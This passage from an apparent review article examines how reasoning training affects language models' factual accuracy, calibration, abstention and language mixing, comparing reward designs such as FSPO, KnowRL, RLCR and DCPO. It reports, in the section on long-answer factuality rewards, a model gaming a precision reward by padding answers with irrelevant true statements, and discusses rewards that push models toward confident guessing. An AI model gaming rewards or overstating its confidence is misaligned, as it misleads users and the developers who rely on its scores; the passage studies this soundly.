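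This result comes from one small model, Olmo 3 Instruct, which isn't primarily a maths model. If its RLVR stage included general chat, as the Think version's did, some of the improvement may have come from the chat training. Even so, the model did not become less factual during RLVR, the stage that causes the decline according to the built-in view.

Becker and colleagues' main experiment gives a reason to suspect imitation instead. They tested what happens when a model learns to imitate answers containing facts it doesn't know. They first asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model several differently worded questions about each claim in a set of crowd-sourced example answers, to find out which claims it knew. They then trained copies of the model on the same prompts, with the same number of refusals among the examples, and varied only which claims the answers contained. When the model knew all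 of the claims, 51.8% of what it later wrote in biographies was true. When it knew half of them, the figure was 39.5%, and when it knew none, 39.1%. The copy trained only on claims the model knew also refused to write 214 biographies, compared with 13 for the copy trained on half-known claims and 4 for the copy trained on unknown ones.

So training on examples full of unfamiliar facts seems to make a model state things whether or not it has learned them. Distillation could easily have this effect, since the teacher is usually much larger and has learned more facts than the student. That would fit the losses of the distilled models. But Becker and colleagues trained on ordinary answers, not reasoning traces, and nobody has checked how many of the facts in DeepSeek-R1's traces were new to the models trained on them.

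### What would settle the question

Yu and colleagues, whose survey is still an unpublished manuscript, set out what a conclusive experiment would look like. It has to change one thing, such as adding a stage of RLVR, and keep everything else the same, including the starting model and the test questions. Call the resulting change in reasoning ability ΔR and the change in factual reliability ΔF. Researchers choose in advance the smallest changes that would matter, δR and δF. There is a trade-off if

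ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF,

and if the uncertainty is small enough to rule out luck in both.

Suppose the researchers set both margins at 2 points. Training raises maths scores by 10 points, with a confidence interval from 7 to 13, and lowers factual accuracy by 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9. The experiment fails the test because the true factual loss could be as small as 1 point, below the 2-point margin. But the best estimate is a loss of 5 points, and a bigger experiment could confirm it.

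None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues examined met their requirements, even when they dropped those about margins and uncertainty. The sources failed for different reasons. The twelve pairs in Yao and colleagues' study differ in data, rewards and method all at once. Chen and colleagues compared different models that also wrote different amounts. When Li and Ng trained their own models, they changed the reasoning training and the factual training together.

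Almost none of the researchers ran the experiment that could have found the trade-off, so these should not be counted as 58 negative results. No one has shown that reasoning training is harmless either. That would require a matched experiment in which the confidence interval for ΔF excluded any loss larger than δF.

A few results come close to testing this. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the HaluEval score rose after RL on maths. It collapsed after SFT on traces, but probably more because of the form of the answers than because of lost knowledge. Tülu 3 lost about a point on TruthfulQA after RLVR, which could easily be chance on a test of 817 questions. If RLVR reliably caused large factual losses, these comparisons and the Olmo 3 one would probably have shown some sign of it. They don't rule out a small loss, or one that appears only after much longer training.

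Yu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning copies of one base model to different rewards, keeping the data and amount of training the same, and repeating each run several times. A large developer has ample resources to do this.

### Adding rewards for facts

Several groups have tried to fix the problem by rewarding factual accuracy directly. Li and Ng proposed one such method, and Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed another in *KnowRL*. Chen and colleagues designed a factual accuracy reward for long answers. If these rewards work without making models worse at maths, the strong reading of the built-in view becomes hard to defend, whatever caused the original losses in accuracy.

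| Method | Starting model | Factual result | Maths result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ng's FSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | HaluEval: 48.0% → 83.0% right | MATH-500: 35.7 → 75.5 |
| KnowRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SimpleQA: 78.0% → 57.7% wrong | AIME 2025: 30.0 → 33.3 |
| KnowRL | Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | SimpleQA: 76.3% → 60.3% wrong | AIME 2025: 26.7 → 36.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Long answers: 45.0% → 68.1% of claims supported | Not part of the main results |

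FSPO, short for factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation, checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, and FSPO adds the average to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer. It then corrects the training signal, called the advantage, sentence by sentence. If an answer with an advantage of +1.73 contains a false sentence, plain GRPO would make every token in that sentence more likely, but FSPO gives those tokens an advantage of −1.73. Likewise, a true sentence in an answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets +0.58.

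Li and Ng applied this to 2,000 questions that came with evidence, and trained the same model on about 8,000 maths problems with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so a misstated theorem in a maths solution would still not be penalised. The large gains in the table also include whatever the model gained from ordinary RL, so a fairer baseline is plain GRPO on the same mixture of questions. Li and Ng report that FSPO did better than that baseline on both HaluEval and MATH-500. But when they raised the number of factual questions to 8,000, the maths score fell, and they suspect that the factual questions were responsible.

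KnowRL similarly scores the reasoning by the share of its factual statements that a knowledge source supports. It also adds 2 points for a right answer and 1 for a refusal, deducts 1 for a wrong answer, and adds or deducts 1 for the format. After this training, the DeepSeek model gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA only because it refused more questions, with refusals rising from 20.3% to 40.7%. Ren and colleagues present the fall in wrong answers as the model learning the limits of its knowledge, but it got about 1.7% of the questions right (5 out of 300) both before and after.

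The factual part of the reward seems to have contributed little. When Ren and colleagues removed the factual score but kept the rewards for right answers and refusals, 60.7% of SimpleQA answers were wrong, only 3 percentage points more than with the full reward. On a Chinese version of the test, the model was wrong less often without the factual score (41.0% against 58.3%). When they kept only the factual score and the format reward, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 80.7%. A model can evidently fill its reasoning with true statements and still get the answer wrong. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes another method, TruthRL, as a three-way reward for correct answers, hallucinations and uncertainty. TruthRL did nearly as well as KnowRL, with 61.0% wrong.

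KnowRL did not clearly improve maths either. The DeepSeek model's gain on AIME 2025 in the table is one extra problem out of 30. Its average score over five attempts rose from 29.3 to 34.0, which is a little more convincing than the single run. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same model fell from 40.9 to 36.9 in the single run but rose slightly in the repeated one. The safest conclusion is that KnowRL did no obvious damage to reasoning.

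Chen and colleagues had a harder problem, because a long answer has no single correct version to match. They first rewarded precision, giving a score of F/(T + 1) to an answer that made T claims, F of them supported by the evidence. Used alone, this reward raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The model had learned to score well by adding true statements that weren't very relevant. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law.

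When training also rewarded the number of true claims, precision rose to 74.5%, but the rate at which a judge model preferred the answers to the original model's fell to 36.9%. Adding a small bonus for answers the judge preferred fixed this. With that bonus and no reward for the number of true claims, the average answer went from 23.5 true claims and 22.1 false ones to 29.0 true and 10.8 false, and the judge preferred it 54.4% of the time. DPO, the main alternative tested, reached nearly the same precision, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons.

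This is the best of the factual results, since the model gave more correct information and didn't just refuse. It shows that long reasoning and factual accuracy can improve together under RL. But Chen and colleagues started from a chat model rather than one that maths training had supposedly damaged, so they haven't shown that their reward can undo such damage or that maths ability would survive training with it. Automatic checkers did all of the marking.

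Wang and colleagues instead targeted answers that reasoning makes wrong. Their method, MARGO, mixes answers written with and without reasoning in each GRPO group. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a bonus of 0.05 for good format. Suppose two of four answers with reasoning are right, as are all four without it. Ignoring the bonus and the division by the standard deviation, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 leaves +0.5 for each right answer and −1.5 for each wrong one. If the group held only the four reasoned answers, the right ones would get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

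Mixing the groups may matter less than this suggests. The prompt determines whether the model reasons, so lowering the score of every reasoned answer by the same amount can't make the model reason less often, and on average it shouldn't change which reasoned answers the model becomes more likely to give. Mixing has the clearest benefit when all the reasoned answers are wrong and some of the direct ones are right. The model would learn nothing from that question under plain GRPO on reasoned answers, while MARGO makes the wrong answers less likely. Wang and colleagues report that MARGO made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B more reliable on factual tests than several baselines did, including other forms of RL on the same questions, and that the models kept their maths ability.

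All of these methods need a known answer or outside evidence to check against, a dependence that *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* also criticises. Checking long answers this way takes a lot of computation. The checker that Chen and colleagues started with took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once, but this required 32 GPUs, as many as they used to update the model.

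## Why right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence

The usual verifier scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake, so a model that is unsure of an answer loses nothing by guessing. This causes some false answers, and removing the cause takes less computation than checking the model's claims against evidence, which takes a lot.

### When guessing pays

A model with a probability p of answering a question correctly has an expected score of p if it guesses and 0 if it says it doesn't know, so guessing is better however small p is. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. Any one date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess scores about 0.003 points on average.

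Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 75%. A guess with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. More generally, OpenAI's paper on the subject shows that a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay above 67%.)

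The same incentive appears in GRPO's training signal. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions that it doesn't know.

| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage if a wrong answer scores 0 | Advantage if a wrong answer scores −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.65 | +1.44 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | −0.38 | −0.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | +0.83 |

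With the usual score, the pushes on guessing total about +1.1 and those on "I don't know" about −1.1, so the model learns to guess even though only one guess in five was right. With the penalty, the totals are about −2.5 and +2.5, so it learns to say "I don't know". The penalty also makes that answer more likely on questions the model never gets right, where the usual score has no effect. But neither score can make "I don't know" more likely if the model never says it.

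OpenAI's paper is mainly about tests rather than training rewards. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its marking scale suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some false claims. Such tests encourage guessing only indirectly, because developers want high scores, whereas RLVR uses the same kind of marking as the reward itself.

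The paper traces the gaps in the model's knowledge to pretraining rather than to these scores. It predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty in such cases, but a right-or-wrong score discourages this.

This argument convincingly identifies the best strategy under such a score, but it doesn't show how far training moves a model towards that strategy. Maths training sets consist mostly of problems that have answers, so a model could learn to always attempt an integral and still answer "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday.

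OpenAI proposes that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering, as some school exams have done, so that a single model could guess more readily at a threshold of 50% than at 90%. TruthRL instead changes the training, with separate rewards for right answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. If these were 1, −1 and 0, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right. KnowRL's rewards put that threshold at 67%, yet the DeepSeek model trained with them still attempted most SimpleQA questions and got nearly all of those wrong. So a better reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the best strategy for it, at least not in a short training run.

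### Measuring calibration

Guessing does less harm if each answer comes with an accurate level of confidence. Researchers usually measure this accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort answers by confidence into groups, often ten, and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them (70%) right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

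A model can have a calibration error of zero without its confidence being much use. If the same model claimed 62% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 62 of its 100 answers are right, but nobody could tell from the number which answers to trust. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Claiming 62% every time gives a Brier score of 0.236. Claiming 70% for the first group and 50% for the second is equally well calibrated but more informative, and gives a score of 0.226.

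Another measure, AUROC, shows only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Confidence during maths training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while they trained it by GRPO on maths problems, with its long reasoning mode switched off. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, and measured it on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also rose, but only from 27.5% to 42.5%. Since more than half of the answers were still wrong, the wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least 0.96.

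The exact figures are doubtful, though. A model's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, which here is at least 0.98 − 0.425 = 0.555. But Ma and colleagues report an error of 0.370 for the same test, so they probably calculated the two results differently or used different questions.

It is also unclear whether calibration got worse overall. Across five maths tests, the average calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose by 11 points and confidence had less room to rise. Ma and colleagues point out that the error can fall just because a model gets more answers right, so they also measured it only where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when they asked the model to state its confidence in words. The experiment does show fairly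 clearly that GRPO made the model put more probability on whatever it wrote.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B by RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then prompted it to give its confidence as a number. It got 63.0% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, so it must have given close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

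Even so, the calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's 0.53, again because accuracy had risen. On six other tests, however, RLVR hardly changed accuracy (53.3% before, 53.9% after) but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers asked for a confidence. They prompted the base model to give one as part of its answer, but added the request to the end of the RLVR model's finished answer, and RLVR had never trained the model to give a confidence.

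The guessing argument explains why a model stops saying "I don't know", but not why it would claim 100% confidence, which earns no more reward than claiming 10%. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that RLVR must lead to overconfidence. They argue that reward is highest only when the model puts all its probability on one correct solution, and that this certainty carries over to similar questions it gets wrong. The first step is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions, like the digit-naming network in *RL's Razor*, also gets the highest reward. The second step is plausible, because a model that has learned to write firm solutions to problems it can solve may well write equally firm ones to problems it can't.

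Overconfidence also predates RLVR. OpenAI's paper reprints a comparison from 2023, before the term RLVR was coined. It shows that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

### Questions that can't be answered

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some leave out essential information, and others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model declines to answer, asks for clarification or points out the problem. Another language model judges the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

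Their best-known result is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from two models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each compared with the chat model it started from. Both learned by imitating reasoning traces, so the result isn't evidence about right-or-wrong rewards. It fits better with Becker and colleagues' finding that models trained to imitate unfamiliar facts rarely refuse to answer.

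The evidence on rewards comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during SFT and preference training, then got worse during RLVR, in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The guessing argument predicts this decline, and the copies from before and after RLVR differ only by that stage. But on questions with missing information, abstention fell sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

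Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary maths problems to test whether models would notice that information was missing. The two reasoning models did worse than their chat counterparts on these problems too, often inventing the missing information and solving the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, helped it get more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same on one set and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

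The reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it. It also cites *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Song, Shi and Zhao, as another study that found reasoning models were worse at abstaining. If a model already has these doubts, developers may only need to teach it to report them, which should be easier than teaching it what it doesn't know. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention with little increase in needless refusals.

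Damani and colleagues cite two studies, by Yoon and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, that found reasoning improves calibration. Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning can make a model more overconfident. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tests. So reasoning about doubt helps a little, even in a model that was not rewarded for expressing it.

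### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that makes honesty worthwhile, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses only 0.25.

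To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose again that the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it subtracts nothing when q equals p. So the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and its expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

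Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were scored only on the negative squared error, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score as well as a right answer given with 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone could teach a model to give wrong answers with 0% confidence. The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0. With the squared error, the certainly wrong answer can never score higher on average than an answer whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

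They compared RLCR with RLVR on HotpotQA and, separately, on maths. They removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy on that subject (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
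| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Maths | SFT, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar subjects, it roughly halved the error compared with RLVR, but a large gap of more than 20 points remained between confidence and accuracy. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict which of the RLVR model's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR in most of these comparisons, but using it requires running two models.

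The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 without that reasoning, compared with 0.34 for the RLVR model that used it. The last row of the table is a small example of how imitation can do harm. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RLCR on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy on other subjects ended up 7 points lower than with RLCR alone.

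The strong reading of the built-in view looks wrong for this ability. RLVR produced a model that was certain of everything, but adding one term to the reward largely fixed this on the subject the model was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. The weaker reading fits well, because the overconfidence appeared when the reward covered only correctness.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Several groups have since disputed that RLCR leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. Ma and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy, and Fan and colleagues found the same with three training runs per method. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares RLCR and RLVR on three models. The figures below are average accuracies on the subject the models were trained on.

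| Study | Model | Subject | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1 | 55.3 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Maths | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | 59.5 | 52.1 |

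RLCR is behind in every row, but usually by less than 3 points. Ma and colleagues describe a bigger loss, partly because they also compare RLCR with a GRPO model that scored 60.4 without having to state its confidence. Asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points, so the calibration reward didn't cause that part of the loss. The later studies were also testing their own rival methods, and may not have tuned RLCR as carefully as its inventors did.

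Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration inevitably loses some accuracy. A model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. If the model is overconfident, the calibration part of the reward makes confident answers less likely, which removes some right answers too. They prove that the two aims partly conflict in this case. But they hold accuracy fixed when working out how to improve calibration, although getting more answers right would also reduce overconfidence. Their proof also covers only a single step of training, whereas Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their own reward is both accurate and well calibrated. Both proofs could hold if a real training run stops well short of that model.

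The reward formula suggests another possible cause. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 0.2 at 10% and nothing at 0%. RLCR may therefore do little to improve a model on the hardest problems, where an honest confidence is low. Ma and colleagues' results fit this. Compared with the GRPO model that also stated its confidence, RLCR did better on three easier tests but worse on AIME 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%) and AIME 2025 (24.1% against 28.3%). The AIME sets are small, so this could be partly chance. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small differences in reward, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

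Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, rewards the solution and the confidence statement separately. The solution's tokens are rewarded if the answer is right, and the confidence statement's tokens are rewarded for being close to a target. The target is a weighted average of the result for that answer and the share of right answers in the whole group. If two of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 62.5% for a right answer and 12.5% for a wrong one. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the five maths tests, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When Fan and colleagues tried it, DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR on maths, but its calibration error (0.217) was no better than plain GRPO's (0.199). So separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy, but the evidence that it improves calibration is weaker.

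Fan and colleagues think the problem is asking models to write their confidence as a number. Models use only a few different values, and right and wrong answers often share the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the model's confidence. This can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can correct it directly without relying on the model happening to write a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose result was unexpected. It was more accurate than GRPO and RLCR on maths and code. When each model answered only the 80% of maths questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 96.2% right, compared with 91.5% for GRPO and 91.0% for RLCR.

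Lee and Lee also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalise it for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost on two of the three models. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which trains on the gap between a model's predicted and actual performance, reports gains in both performance and calibration, including on multi-step tasks. These methods have had little independent testing yet, but their results make it hard to argue that well-calibrated confidence must reduce accuracy in maths.

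Outside maths, the calibration reward (RLCR) can preserve accuracy better than the right-or-wrong reward (RLVR). Lee and Lee tested their maths-trained models on six other sets of questions, half of them about facts. RLVR lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these from 51.4% to 47.2%, while RLCR left it at 51.0%. For the distilled Llama model, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.5% with RLVR and to 42.1% with RLCR. Qwen2.5-7B improved with both, though slightly more with RLVR. A developer who compared the two rewards only on maths would see RLCR's small disadvantage there but miss the accuracy it preserved on other questions in two of the models.

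## Language mixing and unreadable reasoning after pure reinforcement learning

The best-known case of unreadable reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by pure reinforcement learning, without example answers to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature*) reports that training raised the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The developers had put almost no constraints on the traces because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

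### Why the reward allowed it

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the correct tags. Neither part depended on the language or clarity of the reasoning. DeepSeek set β, the strength of the KL penalty for departing from a reference model, to only 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer discouraged habits the model had already acquired.

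But mixing would grow steadily only if it were linked to right answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for such a link in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and then trained by GRPO. They gave English maths problems to copies of the model saved at different points in the training. At the start, 25% of the answers mixed languages, and these earned an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for answers in one language. The share of mixed answers rose to 66% after 400 steps and 100% after 1,800.

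This is a neat example of a habit spreading, even though it isn't scored, because it accompanies success, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues say mixed answers consistently did better, yet in their figures mixed answers did worse at step 1,200 (0.56 against 0.61). The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each copy probably wrote only 64 answers. It is also odd that a model mixed languages in every answer to an English problem when the larger distilled R1 models in the same study never did.

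Their comparison of finished models used 500 maths problems translated into Chinese.

| Model | Main training after the base model | Answers that switch language | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.08% |
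| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pure reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR, with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's outputs | 21.2% | 0.24% |

The reasoning models mix languages more than the chat models do, as one would expect if RLVR were the cause. But R1-Zero switched languages in fewer answers than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero also wrote a larger share of its text in the other language, so it apparently switched rarely but stayed in that language for longer. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method, which always took the most probable token, may have affected the result. They also call their claim about RLVR preliminary, because most of these models had been through several kinds of training.

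Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can also increase language mixing. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared three distilled R1 models with the models they started from, using logic puzzles in six languages. All three mixed languages more after distillation, even though DeepSeek had removed traces with mixed languages from the training examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would encourage a model to reason in those languages when the question is in, say, French.

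### The reward for keeping to one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

A 1,000-word trace with 200 words in another language gets 0.8, which the program adds to the usual score. Without the format reward, a right answer with that trace gets 1.8 in total, a right answer in one language gets 2, and a wrong answer in one language gets 1.

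The effect of the language reward depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right, but four have a fifth of their words in another language. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, every advantage would be zero. With the language reward, the mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the consistent answers get +1 and the mixed ones −1. Now suppose only two of the eight are right, both of them mixed, and the six wrong answers are each in one language. The right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, the same as without the language reward. On hard problems like this one, training can still make mixing more common, which may be one reason R1 never stopped mixing languages.

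Guo and colleagues tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with it and without it. The consistency of the model's language fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. Because the two runs differed only in the reward, they provide better evidence that rewarding only the answer increases mixing than the comparison of finished models does. They also show that developers can prevent most of the loss of consistency with only a small drop in coding scores.

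DeepSeek measured this loss in performance on a small model that had already learned to imitate reasoning traces, not on R1 itself. The loss was slight and appeared only in code. Later papers by Li et al. and Wang et al. both cite it as a sign that language mixing helps models reason, but they give the result rather more weight than the experiment justifies.

### The readable examples

DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of readable reasoning. The developers collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting the rest. DeepSeek-V3 translated any mixed reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. The developers then fine-tuned the base model on these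 examples before starting reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore helped make the reasoning readable here, although it caused most of the harm in Huan and colleagues' maths experiment.

The rewritten traces use "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. R1's reasoning sounds friendly largely because of this rewriting. Guo and colleagues say that users find the first person more engaging, but warn that it may also lead to unwarranted trust in the model.

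The scores at each stage might suggest that readability was expensive.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After RL with the language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
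| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The model in the middle column, which scored 59.0 on AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9, had not yet had any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had trained it from the base model, which scored 15.6, and not from R1-Zero, so the fall does not measure the effect of making R1-Zero readable. It is fairer to compare R1-Zero with the last column, where the gap on AIME is only about 4 points and the newer model is better at code. The gap of 14 points on the Chinese olympiad is stronger evidence of a loss, and even the finished R1, after further general training, reached only 78.8 there. But R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 on the same number of chips, so the difference may come from the amount of reinforcement learning rather than the style of the traces.

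### Whether mixing helps a model reason

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages is useful by blocking every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese versions of the 500 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But on 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only in Chinese.

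Some of the switches look sensible. In a Chinese trace, the model used the English word "undefined" to describe division by zero. The word takes one token, whereas its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

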